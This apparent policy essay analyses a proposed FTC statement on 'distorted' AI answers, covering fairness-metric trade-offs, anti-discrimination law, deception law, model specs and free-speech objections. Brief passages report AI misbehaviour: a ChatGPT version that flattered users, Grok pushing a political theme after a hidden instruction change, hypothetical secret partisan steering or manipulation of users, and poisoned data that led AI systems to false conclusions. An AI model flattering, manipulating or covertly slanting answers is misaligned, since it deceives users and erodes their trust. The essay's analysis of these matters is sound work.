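The software flags 700 of the 1,000 younger applicants who would fall behind. Since 80% of the younger people it flags would fall behind, it must flag 875 in all, including 175 of the 1,000 who would have paid, or 17.5%. It flags 280 of the 400 older applicants who would fall behind. At the same 80% rate, it must flag 350 older people in all, including 70 of the 1,600 who would have paid, or 4.4%.

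A flag is equally likely to be correct for both age groups, but a reliable younger applicant is four times as likely to be flagged as a reliable older one. The company could equalise these false positive rates only by making something else unequal. In each cell below, the first figure is for younger applicants and the second is for older ones.

| Setting | PPV | False negative rate | False positive rate |
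|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 17.5%, 4.4% |
| Fewer flags for younger applicants | 80%, 80% | 82.5%, 30% | 4.4%, 4.4% |
| More flags for older applicants | 80%, 50% | 30%, 30% | 17.5%, 17.5% |

No setting can equalise all three measures unless the groups have the same base rate or the software never flags a reliable applicant. This follows from the arithmetic, so better engineering can get round it only by eliminating false flags.

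Both alternatives in the table also produce more mistakes in total, but a smaller adjustment doesn't have to. Suppose the company raises the threshold for flagging younger applicants, so that the software wrongly flags 75 fewer of them but misses 75 more who will fall behind. The number of mistakes about younger applicants stays at 475, while their false positive rate drops from 17.5% to 10%.

Counting correct predictions can't show which threshold is better, because someone has to decide whether it is worse to refuse a home to a person who would have paid or to rent to a person who won't. This is the problem of inductive risk again. The original threshold was no more neutral, because the company had to choose that one too. The company could give landlords a probability instead of a flag, but then each landlord would have to choose a threshold.

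### Corrections that make a system less accurate

The best argument for the FTC's view is mathematical. Suppose a developer finds the most accurate model it can, then searches again among only the models that treat groups equally in some respect. The second search can't find a model that is more accurate on the same data, and will usually find a less accurate one. In the tenant example, equalising the false positive rates by flagging fewer younger applicants lowers the share of correct predictions from 83% to 74%.

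In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro used about 300,000 American credit scores to estimate how much profit lenders would lose by correcting for racial disparities. They assumed a loan was worth making if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A lender that had to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants from every racial group kept about 93% of its maximum profit. One that had to approve the same share of all applicants from each group kept about 70%. The lost profit came from rejecting people whose scores made them good risks, or approving people whose scores made them bad ones.

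Customers could reasonably complain if a company sold such a system as the most accurate it could build and hid the constraint, even if the company meant to comply with anti-discrimination law.

A US government programme once came close to what the FTC describes. In the 1980s, public employment offices in many states gave job-seekers an aptitude test and sent employers percentile scores that compared each person only with others of the same racial or ethnic group. A Black applicant and a white applicant who gave identical answers got different percentiles. An employer who thought the percentiles ranked everyone together would have been misled.

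In 1989 a National Research Council panel recommended keeping the adjustment because the test predicted job performance only modestly and its mistakes fell more heavily on capable minority applicants. But the panel also wanted employers to receive a second, unadjusted score, which would have removed the deception. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress instead banned adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. Federal law therefore already prohibits the most direct way of altering a hiring score to equalise results, so no state can require it.

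Other corrections withhold information from a system rather than altering its scores afterwards. In 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums because of their sex. Suppose 12% of young men and 8% of young women make a claim each year, and an insurer has equal numbers of both. If it ignores sex, it will predict a 10% risk for each young customer. That prediction is less precise, but it isn't false, since 10% of these customers do make a claim.

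The earlier predictions weren't final either, because the insurer would change them again if it learned how far each person drove. A person belongs to many groups with different accident rates, and there may be no single rate that is the person's true risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A regulator who accuses an insurer of departing from the accurate prediction has to say which information that prediction should use. "Everything the insurer knows" is a possible answer, but the European court ruled against using a person's sex.

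Some measured losses of accuracy may also come from faulty records. If managers underrate women, a hiring system trained to predict managers' ratings will underrate them too. Correcting the system will make it worse at predicting the ratings, but may make it better at finding good workers. A developer needs independent evidence, such as the illness records that Obermeyer and colleagues had, before assuming that a correction helps in this way.

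The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law adds that such systems can't reliably forecast human behaviour. This is a good reason to distrust a score, but a correction can still make a weak predictor less accurate. The committee's stronger point is that the FTC cites no documented case in which a company deceived a consumer by complying with a civil rights or AI law.

### Conduct and speech

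The ACLU objects that the FTC has misunderstood what anti-discrimination law regulates. Refusing someone a job, a home or credit because of their race is conduct, not speech, and the Supreme Court held in 1973 that the First Amendment doesn't protect advertising for illegal discrimination in hiring. The ACLU therefore argues that a law against discriminatory decisions doesn't compel "false results" any more than a law against outdoor fires does.

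This is convincing for the decision itself, since a landlord who accepts a tenant because the law requires it hasn't said anything false about her. It is less convincing for the score. If a software company estimates that an applicant has a 30% chance of falling behind on rent and tells the landlord 15%, it has given him false information, whatever he then does. A state can avoid this problem by leaving the estimate unchanged and limiting what landlords may do with it.

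Anti-discrimination law can make predictions less accurate, and the conduct argument shows only that a legislature may accept this, as European law does for car insurance. People can reasonably think that a careful young man shouldn't pay more because other young men drive badly, even if his sex helps to predict accidents.

### Answers that no later event can check

Researchers can use records of rent payments, insurance claims and illnesses to find out what a correction did. Much of what people ask an AI assistant is never tested this way. Suppose a landlord asks whether to accept an applicant, and the assistant replies that she has a 10% chance of falling behind on rent and that he should take her. If he asks about many applicants, he can eventually check the percentages, but no record will show whether a 10% risk was worth taking.

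Explanations are even harder to check. If a user asks why Black Americans are less likely than white Americans to own their homes, an assistant could emphasise present incomes, inherited wealth or past discrimination by lenders. Economists can test parts of each explanation, for instance by measuring how much of the gap remains between families with the same income. But part of the difference in income may result from past discrimination, so the same figures can support different emphases. If a developer secretly trained its assistant to stress discrimination, or to play it down, no later event would show how much emphasis was correct.

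Colorado's laws mostly leave such answers alone. The 2024 Act exempted question-answering systems whose usage policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content, unless they played a substantial part in an important decision. This content requirement was vague and could have influenced what assistants told people, so it supports the FTC's complaint better than the duty to avoid discrimination in hiring or lending does. The 2026 law drops the content requirement. It exempts an assistant that nobody markets or intends for important decisions, provided its usage policy forbids using its output in them. The FTC's main example of a state law that distorts AI answers therefore hardly applies to the general-purpose assistants whose marketing the FTC quotes.

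## Can buyers' expectations supply the baseline?

The seventh candidate baseline is what an assistant's maker leads customers to expect. It gives the FTC its strongest defence, because deception law compares a product with what the seller conveyed about it and doesn't require anyone to know what an ideal product would be like.

### A promise in place of a neutral truth

Around 1930, several lumber companies sold a yellow pine as "California white pine". In *FTC v. Algoma Lumber Co.* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against the name. Justice Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that buyers are entitled to get what they choose, even if they choose out of caprice or ignorance. The FTC (1983) cites this case in its policy statement on deception for the rule that the agency takes consumers' preferences as given and need not decide whether they are objectively justified. By the same rule,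 people who want an assistant with no political loyalties don't have to prove that such an assistant gives better answers.

In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026), a privacy lawyer who advised the former FTC chair Lina Khan, thinks the proposed statement sounds as if the agency intends to sue companies whose assistants give liberal answers. But he finds that its legal analysis covers only statements about AI models, not the models' answers. On his reading, a company may make its chatbot as "woke" as it likes, provided it doesn't claim otherwise, explicitly or by implication.

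Suppose a company advertises an assistant with "no political agenda" but secretly instructs it to describe one party's candidates more favourably. The company has made an explicit claim, reasonable customers would believe it, and the FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers. The secret instruction proves the claim false, so the FTC would not have to define a neutral description of a candidate. The company could not defend itself by showing that the favoured party had better policies.

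The FTC has even enforced a promise to be free of bias. In January 2025 it finalised an order against IntelliVision, which had advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias" and, the FTC alleged, lacked evidence for the claim. Sayyed, a critic of the proposed statement, cites the case as an ordinary and proper use of deception law. But bias in that case meant unequal error rates, which a tester can measure using photographs of people whose identities are known.

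Political bias is harder to prove without a hidden instruction, because the FTC would have to infer the agenda from the assistant's answers and could not rely only on statements about the model. Sometimes the answers are enough proof. Moriarty describes complaints by Utah, Texas and Arkansas that Snap called its My AI chatbot safe and age-appropriate although it gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent. Hardly anyone would call that advice age-appropriate. But if an assistant's answers on gun control merely seemed to favour one side, the FTC would need a standard for how much was too much.

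### From slogans to an implied promise

Companies rarely promise anything as specific as "no political agenda", so the FTC relies on an implied promise. Moriarty points out that the Commission in effect treats all AI companies, even those that have never mentioned politics, as claiming that their models won't lean left.

The 1983 policy gives the FTC some support, because it states that anyone who sells a product implies that the product is fit for its purpose. A shop that sells a ladder implies that the ladder will hold a person's weight, and a company that sells an assistant arguably implies that the assistant will try to answer the question.

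However, the Commission has refused to take this reasoning very far. Its 1984 decision in *International Harvester* concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel when someone opened the fuel cap. The Commission's own lawyers argued that selling a tractor implied a basic level of safety, so the maker's silence about the danger was deceptive. The Commission replied that treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept "virtually without limits", and it condemned the silence as unfair instead. The proposed statement takes no position on unfairness, so it can't use that solution.

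Moriarty gives examples of other promises the FTC could infer from the sale of an assistant. Users might reasonably expect a company to train its models only on lawfully acquired data, or to recommend products without regard to its advertisers' interests. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* notes that the FTC had already reasoned this way about Apple News in February 2026, when it warned that the service's choice of stories might deceive readers. The fact that many people would welcome such promises doesn't show that the companies made them.

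The Commission does cite some marketing, including the slogans "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, objects that the Commission combines different companies' slogans into one promise by the whole industry. He calls the slogans puffery, the legal term for exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. Under the 1983 policy, the FTC generally won't pursue puffery, and sellers aren't responsible for outlandish readings of their advertisements. For example, a bakery may sell Danish pastry made in America even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark.

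The same policy shows that a slogan is not always harmless. It describes a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle". The Commission rejected the defence of puffery because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable. "Thinking partner" seems too vague to promise anything about politics. xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" is closer to a factual claim, because a company can train a model either to seek the truth or to slant its answers in favour of a political ally. Sayyed is too quick to treat the two phrases alike. But even if xAI's slogan is a promise, it can't bind OpenAI or Anthropic.

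ICLE adds that the companies' terms of service contradict any promise of accuracy. OpenAI warns that its outputs "may not always be accurate", and xAI tells Grok's users to do their own research. ICLE reviewed the policies of six companies and found that none claims perfect accuracy or complete ideological neutrality. But the Commission already exempts honest errors, so these warnings don't rebut its charge. A user who knows that an answer may contain mistakes still doesn't know whether the company deliberately distorted it for commercial gain.

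### What do users expect?

When the meaning of an implied claim isn't clear, the 1983 policy may require evidence of how consumers understand it. In one of its examples, the Leonard Porter company sold souvenirs in Alaska without labels of origin, and FTC lawyers alleged that buyers believed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The Commission dismissed the complaint in 1976 because, although the allegation was plausible, nobody had shown that buyers believed this.

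The Commission holds itself to a lower standard in the proposed statement. According to Sayyed, its main evidence about expectations is a claim that consumers accept AI outputs without checking the facts over 90% of the time. The Commission cites a Forbes article whose headline gives the figure as 91% and attributes it to Anthropic.

The number appears to come from a study of how skilfully people use AI. Anthropic (2026) had one of its models look for signs of 11 habits, including checking facts, in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. The study counted conversations, not outputs, and covered only Claude's users. It could not detect people who compared an answer with what they already knew or looked it up elsewhere. Some conversations, such as requests to reword an email, may also have contained little to check. In 85.7% of all the conversations, users refined Claude's work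 over several exchanges instead of accepting the first response, but people can refine a letter without doubting any fact in it.

Even a perfect measurement would show only that people rely on AI, not that they expect it to pursue accuracy alone. Sayyed points out that people may rely just as heavily on a system they expect to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. Most customers follow a pharmacist's advice without checking it, but they also expect her to obey the law and refuse some requests. The figure does suggest that a deception could do a lot of harm, because few users would notice it.

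State Attorneys General (2026) oppose the Commission on other points but agree that consumers rely on what AI companies say publicly about their models. They also cite a Pew survey in which one in three Americans under 50 reported using chatbots daily. The Pew survey measured use, and the surveys of perceived slant described earlier measured reactions to answers. None of these surveys measured what people expected from an assistant when they chose it.

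The FTC can use surveys to find out what buyers expect. In a case against ECM BioFilms, a company that sold an additive for plastics, it used consumer surveys to show that many people expected "biodegradable" plastic to break down within about five years. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's decision in 2017. The surveys gave a vague word a definite meaning, so the FTC didn't need a theory of true biodegradability.

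A similar survey about "unbiased" AI might not give such a usable result. Suppose 40% of people take the word to mean that an assistant doesn't favour either party, and 35% that it follows the evidence even when one party objects. Under the 1983 policy, a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and a seller whose claim has several reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. If one party denied that humans were warming the planet, an assistant would disappoint the first group by stating the fact plainly and the second by giving both parties equal space.

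The FTC could reply that buyers can't reasonably expect even-handedness about a settled fact. That is sensible, but the FTC would then be deciding which questions are settled, and a survey of buyers' expectations was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Several aims and many good answers

The Commission concedes that users may reasonably expect a chatbot to balance "succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives" (quoted by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*). Someone may even ask for an inaccurate answer for entertainment. Sayyed replies that the Commission must therefore explain which undisclosed objectives violate users' expectations.

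The difficulty is that which answer is better can depend on how much weight each quality gets. Suppose a user asks whether to refinance a mortgage, and testers score two answers on a ten-point scale. The detailed answer gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, while the short one gets 7 for accuracy and 8 for clarity. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the detailed answer scores 9w + 5(1 − w), or 5 + 4w, and the short one scores 7w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − w. The detailed answer scores higher only when w is more than 0.6.

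A company that uses a weight of 0.5 will choose the short answer and knowingly give up some accuracy. The Commission would presumably allow this, since it accepts that users want clarity too. If the company also gave weight to avoiding stereotypes, it would be making the same kind of trade-off, so a loss of accuracy alone can't explain why one choice is acceptable and the other deceptive.

The Commission could instead ask whose interests an objective serves. Clarity serves the user, while recommending a vacuum cleaner in return for a secret payment serves the company. This test works well for those two cases, but less well when a developer trains its assistant to avoid stereotypes because it believes this will give women better career advice. People who disagree about whether the advice is better will also disagree about whom the training serves.

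What users want also depends on the product. ACT, a trade association for app developers, points out that "best output" means different things for a creative-writing tool and for an assistant designed for children. The FTC could address this by examining each product's marketing separately. General-purpose assistants would still be the hardest case, because their makers advertise them for almost every use.

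Some questions may have no best answer, even for one user. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. ChatGPT chose Franklin Roosevelt, Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King Jr. Claude and Gemini both chose Roosevelt, King and Henry Ford, though in different orders. Their runners-up, and ChatGPT's, differed more. Someone could reasonably leave out Einstein because he did most of his famous work before he moved to the United States, or include him because he later became a citizen. ZwillGen concludes that none of the lists is wrong and none is objectively the best.

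This demonstration used one question, and the chatbots agreed on two names out of three. It also doesn't show that a company may choose among good answers however it likes. A travel agent who advertises independent advice but secretly takes commission from a hotel in Rome deceives customers, even if that hotel is as good as any other there.

The travel agent example shows a flaw in the Commission's test. As ZwillGen quotes it, the test is whether the company deliberately gave users "a worse output" to serve some other aim. If the hotel is as good as the others, the agent would pass. The Commission could instead ask only whether the company concealed an aim that it had led customers to think it didn't have. That test would catch the agent without requiring the Commission to rank hotels.

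### Would disclosure solve the problem?

If the problem is concealment, a company could tell users about any aims they wouldn't expect, and the Commission would accept a prominent enough notice. A Catholic publisher could do this easily by putting "Catholic" in its assistant's name. The makers of general-purpose assistants have a harder task, because they first have to know which of their aims users don't expect.

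OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the guidance on five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, honesty and openness, support for human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Both values favour explaining a contested question over pressing one answer, but neither determines which questions are contested.

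The earlier Spec, from February 2025, was more specific. It instructed ChatGPT to "assume an objective point of view" and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). On moral questions, ChatGPT was generally to describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, but to say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want to adjudicate morality broadly, but an exception for human rights is still a moral judgment, even if most users share it.

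In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed, to lean towards giving balanced information on political questions and, like professionals who deal with the public, generally not to volunteer political opinions. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example to produce one-sided arguments for debate practice.

These documents are valuable as disclosures because they describe what the companies are aiming for, which is the information the Commission accuses companies of hiding. Journalists and researchers can compare the rules with the assistants' behaviour and tell the public about any differences, just as product reviewers read specifications that most buyers ignore.

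But few users are likely to have read them. The earlier Spec ran to 63 pages, and TechYes quotes Joanne Jang of OpenAI, who worried that not many people would have time to process its nuances. The 1983 policy warns that fine print may not correct a misleading impression, because many people never read it. A document on a separate website would probably be no more effective, and the Commission has already said that a line in the terms of service isn't enough. Someone would have to survey users to find out whether these documents have changed what people expect.

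The documents also describe the products incompletely. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec. A customer who talks to a bank's assistant also can't learn what instructions the bank gives the assistant from a document OpenAI or Anthropic wrote.

Displaying a company's stated aim more prominently would not settle what counts as objective. Suppose OpenAI displayed the words "ChatGPT aims for an objective point of view" above every conversation. Users would know the company's aim, and the FTC could enforce the sentence as a claim. But to decide whether an answer about abortion had kept to that claim, the agency would have to say what an objective point of view on abortion is.

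### What "best" would have to mean

The Commission infers a promise that companies aim for the best possible output, but "best" also has several possible meanings.

The best answer could mean whatever each user would judge best. This fits the idea that the FTC takes preferences as given, but many people prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* calls the withdrawal a subjective editorial decision about what serves customers. If users' immediate preferences defined the best answer, OpenAI might have broken its promise by making ChatGPT less flattering.

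"Best" could also mean best in the company's honest opinion. The 1983 policy supports this reading, since it generally leaves honest opinions alone but allows the FTC to act against opinions a seller doesn't hold. Under this reading, the FTC could act against the company described earlier that released answers it thought inferior, but not against a developer that believed its adjusted answers were best.

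The Commission also wants to cover sincere developers, and Sayyed agrees that a company's motive is no defence. A lumber company that sells yellow pine as white pine misleads its customers whatever its reasons. But the promise the Commission infers is about what a company is trying to do, so the company's beliefs help determine whether the promise is true. A developer that sincerely tries to give the best answers has kept that promise, even if it is mistaken about which answers are best.

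To find that developer deceptive, the Commission needs "best" to mean what is best regardless of what the user or the company thinks. It can consult the records to find how many women were in the Senate in 1950, but to determine the best answer on whether abortion should be legal, it needs the neutral baseline that the appeal to expectations was meant to replace. The FTC also appeals to expectations in its announcement, which describes consumers as expecting "objectivity and accuracy". Even if consumers do expect objectivity, that doesn't establish which answer is objective.

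Narrower promises avoid this problem. Sayyed recommends that the FTC confine its theory to claims it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. ZwillGen similarly recommends relying on the existing substantiation rule, which requires a company to have evidence for its claims. The table applies their advice to some possible advertisements.

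| Advertised claim | What could show that it was false | Would the FTC need a neutral answer to compare? |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody pays us for recommendations" | Payment records | No |
| "We never instruct it to favour a party" | The instructions and training guidelines | No |
| "It scored 95% on our published test of even-handedness" | Repeating the test | No, although the test itself may be poor |
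| "It is politically unbiased" | A secret partisan instruction, or answers that break a standard most buyers share | Not if there is such an instruction or standard; otherwise, yes |
| "It gives the best possible answer" | Evidence that another answer was better | Not for settled facts; on contested questions, yes |

If a company makes a claim like the first three, the FTC can already hold it to that claim under the 1983 policy. The proposed statement depends mainly on the last claim, which the companies it quotes have not explicitly made.

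## When may a regulator presume a neutral baseline?

Courts sometimes presume things that nobody has proved. In many American states, a court will presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, so that the family can settle the estate. The presumption may be false, but it is reasonable because the family can't wait forever and the court can correct its mistake if the person comes home.

The FTC could defend a neutral baseline in a similar way. Even if philosophers never agree on what an undistorted answer to a contested question would be, the agency might protect people better by acting as if there were one. There might also be a correct answer about abortion that the FTC has no right to enforce. So whether a baseline exists is a separate question from whether a regulator may presume one. Critics object that regulators make mistakes, take sides, lack authority over citizens' opinions,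 and frighten companies into telling people too little.

### Regulators make mistakes

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they are infallible. The opinion may be wholly or partly true, and even if it is false, people who never hear it tend to forget why the accepted view is right. Mill's example was Marcus Aurelius, whom he thought the gentlest and most enlightened ruler of his time. Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed they would destroy Roman society.

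Mill knew that governments have to act on opinions that might be wrong. He thought they could presume an opinion was true if it had survived every attempt to refute it, but could not assume its truth "for the purpose of not permitting its refutation".

By that test, the FTC's proposal is milder than censorship. A developer could keep its answers if it gave users a prominent notice, and it could challenge the FTC in court. But the notice would have to dispel the idea that the system aims to give the best possible answer. Szóka and colleagues object that a developer usually shapes its system's answers the way it does because it thinks this makes them better. The notice would therefore require the developer to publish the FTC's opinion of its work instead of its own.

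Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation give two recent examples of officials getting facts wrong. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now calls that conclusion "not an evidence-based claim". In 2025 the White House criticised a former official for correctly denying that the 2020 presidential election was "rigged and stolen". If the FTC took its facts from the rest of the government, it could accuse a developer of distortion over an assistant's correct answer. A court would probably examine the medical evidence for itself, but officials can be wrong even about settled facts, where the case for a baseline is strongest.

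### The FTC's examples lean one way

The FTC warns about developers who want to correct "historical injustices" or promote "equity". It also mentions employees' political agendas, which could be of any kind, but Americans associate every specific aim it names with the left.

The three advocacy groups point out that the FTC could have used Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI, as an example. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Later that year, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The first episode comes close to what the FTC fears, since somebody secretly gave an assistant a political instruction. The groups say that the FTC has never acted against xAI.

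They also contrast xAI's $200 million military contract, awarded in July 2025 shortly after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", with President Trump's later order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts of the same maximum value that summer, and its dispute with Anthropic was largely about the company's limits on military use.

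Moriarty makes a better comparison. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented when the agency referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department. He wrote that the complaint's use of Section 5 conflicted with the First Amendment. Moriarty considers the state complaints against Snap, described earlier, a straightforward use of deception law. He acknowledges that Ferguson may have had a good reason to dissent, since the FTC's complaint is not public. But the Commission no longer has members from the opposing party who could confirm or dispute that.

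Some critics exaggerate. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, an article by the media advocacy group Free Press, connects the proposal with the FTC's August 2026 statement on disparate impact and warns that the FTC could punish a company whose model included information about slavery. But on the FTC's own theory, accurate information about slavery isn't a distortion.

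A rule can apply to both sides even if its examples are one-sided. Under the draft, a developer that secretly trained its assistant to play down slavery out of patriotism would be as liable as one that exaggerated it. The FTC could also say that it chose its examples because Americans see most assistants as left-leaning. But when a rule depends heavily on officials' judgment, companies look to the examples to learn what officials dislike. A biased official can do little harm in a dispute about a number in the Senate's records, but much more when only the official's judgment determines whether an answer is distorted.

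### Being right doesn't confer authority

Even if the commissioners were impartial and never made mistakes, they might lack the authority to rule on contested answers. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines someone replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient would live longer without butter, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to take the patient's butter away.

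The objection is strongest for people who think the state should be neutral between views of the good life. Suppose a mother asks an assistant whether she should give up her job while her children are small, and the developer has trained it to emphasise the value of a parent at home. If the FTC called the assistant's answer distorted, it would be telling citizens who share the developer's view that their idea of family life departs from the normal one. Those citizens would have grounds for complaint even if the FTC were right about families. Nobody has similar grounds when the state takes a position on a question of fact, such as how many senators there were in 1950.

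People who reject liberal neutrality, as Joseph Raz did, may accept that a state can promote good ways of life, but they still need a reason to give the FTC that job. Public Knowledge and its co-authors argue that Congress never did, because Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and contains no standard for AI answers. Congress could answer this objection with a new law, but that wouldn't satisfy believers in neutrality, who think even an elected majority may not establish an official view of the good life.

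### Answers that offend nobody

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that favours limited government, expects companies to respond to a vague standard by making their answers as bland as possible. Its example is Ronald Reagan. An AI can easily state that he was the fortieth president, but explaining why he won is much harder. Historians could emphasise inflation, the hostages in Iran, Jimmy Carter's weakness as a candidate or Reagan's charm, and a company can't know in advance which emphasis an official will consider ideological.

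Suppose a detailed answer about the 1980 election brings a company $100,000 a year in subscriptions, but raises the chance of an investigation by one percentage point. If an investigation would cost $20 million in legal fees and lost business, the expected cost is 0.01 × $20 million, or $200,000. The company will replace the answer with a vaguer one, even if its lawyers are certain they would win in court. Its users may lose useful information worth far more than $100,000, but the company has no reason to count that loss.

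State officials and a future FTC could add to the uncertainty. The foundation notes that states enforce their own deception laws, so California might define a distorted answer differently, and that a future FTC might decide that "reality has a socialist bias" and pursue assistants that praise free markets.

There is less evidence about how strongly companies would react. Meta announced looser rules on hateful posts in January 2025, a month before the FTC opened its inquiry into "censorship" by technology companies. The inquiry therefore can't explain the change, though the three advocacy groups suggest it helped to persuade Meta. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid bland answers, since people on both sides of an issue tend to dislike refusals and vague answers.

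### The free-speech argument

American critics usually frame these objections as First Amendment arguments. They rely most on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas had tried to limit how social media companies choose and arrange posts because it thought the companies were biased against conservatives. The Supreme Court said that correcting the balance of private speech is "no job for government".

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation ask readers to imagine an agency applying the same policy to newspapers. The agency would announce that newspapers promise the truth and that readers rely on this promise, so any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups think nobody would regard this as ordinary consumer protection.

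The FTC faced almost exactly this case in 2004, when the campaign group MoveOn asked it to investigate whether Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. Szóka and colleagues recall that Timothy Muris, the Republican chairman, refused because there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". The Encyclopedia Americana made an even bolder promise in 1922, when it said it would be free of political, religious and social prejudice "of any kind".

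The newspaper comparison is good but imperfect. Everyone can read the same newspaper article, so rivals can expose its slant, but an assistant writes a separate answer for each user in private. *Moody* also concerned companies that select other people's posts, and the Court returned the cases to lower courts without a final ruling on the laws. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether the Constitution protects an algorithm that only shows users what it predicts they will like. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that users have their own right to receive information. That is a plausible argument for protecting AI answers, but the Court has not decided the question.

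Szóka and colleagues conclude that the FTC can't police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself. This is true of Fox's slogan, but the FTC can police the narrower promises described earlier without policing objectivity, such as a promise never to instruct an assistant to favour a party.

### The case for acting

Defenders of the proposal can point to how many people a hidden influence might reach. FDD, a foreign-policy think tank that calls the proposal an important step, cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 60% read the AI summaries that appear above search results. In an earlier Pew study, people clicked on a source cited in such a summary only 1% of the time. A newspaper owner who orders a change in editorial line affects that paper's readers, but an executive at a large AI company could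 affect hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon, and few of them would check what they were told.

FDD is mainly worried about foreign governments. Some of them publish large amounts of free material partly so that AI companies will use it, a practice called model grooming. FDD found that American models disproportionately cite state-aligned media when answering questions about international conflicts. It also cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with a dataset. AI systems that used the data reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the tampering only 6% of the time.

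This evidence supports concern about hidden influence more than it supports the FTC's theory. A developer may not know that foreign propaganda has affected its model, and the FTC exempts unintended errors. FDD recognises this gap and asks the agency to cover undisclosed foreign influence too.

Another defence concerns the individual user. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is a kind of hidden influence that undermines people's control over their own decisions. Suppose a developer secretly trains its assistant to choose whatever arguments will make each user support a carbon tax. Even if the tax is a good policy and every argument is accurate, users have a complaint, because someone was trying to change their minds without telling them. This is probably the best moral argument for the FTC's proposal, and it doesn't need a neutral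 baseline. However, it applies only to concealment, so it gives the FTC no reason to object to a developer that argues openly for a carbon tax.

Defenders can also say that declining to regulate isn't neutral. If the government does nothing, the owners of a few companies will decide how assistants answer political questions, and, as Robert Hale might have pointed out, property and contract law will protect them in doing so. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks inaction needs no justification. But if both action and inaction favour someone, the FTC still has to show that its influence would be better than the companies'.

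Szóka and colleagues would leave the problem to the market, since users can put the same question to several assistants and compare the answers. Comparing works when the assistants differ, but if they share a slant, the user will see agreement and may mistake it for accuracy. Public Knowledge and its co-authors would use competition law to address the small number of companies, which could give users more choice without requiring anyone to rule on answers. But this might take years, and new companies could train on much the same text.

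Several opponents accept parts of the proposal. Sayyed (2026) agrees with the FTC that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. The Cato Institute credits the FTC with drawing attention to the free-speech problems of state AI laws. But neither wants the FTC to take a broad view of its power over AI answers.

### Does the objection prove too much?

Few of the FTC's critics would accept both that Colorado may not ban algorithmic discrimination and that OpenAI may not score ChatGPT for political bias. Yet both conclusions follow if it is wrong for anyone to act on a disputed baseline.

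Purnell and Thierer (2026), writing for a free-market think tank in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, agree with the FTC that Colorado made a mistake but argue that the FTC then repeats it. They consider developers different from governments because a company that builds political values into its own product isn't forcing them on anyone. They compare AI to video games, which often express political values without a warning on the box. The distinction between a government and a company is sound, though it would be weaker if people had only one or two assistants to choose from. The video game comparison is poor because people don't usually play video games to find out whether a policy would work.

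Some critics of the FTC's proposal support anti-discrimination law, which also needs baselines. Free Press (2026), for example, says that the FTC should enforce the law against civil rights abuses and against false claims about verifiable performance, but shouldn't judge whether "ideological" speech is accurate. Yet to decide whether a strength test unlawfully excludes women from a warehouse job, a court has to decide how much strength the job requires. But elected legislatures wrote anti-discrimination laws, decades of court cases have made them more definite, and an employer can defend itself with evidence about the job. A regulator could therefore act on a disputed baseline under similar conditions, but the FTC's proposal does not yet meet them.

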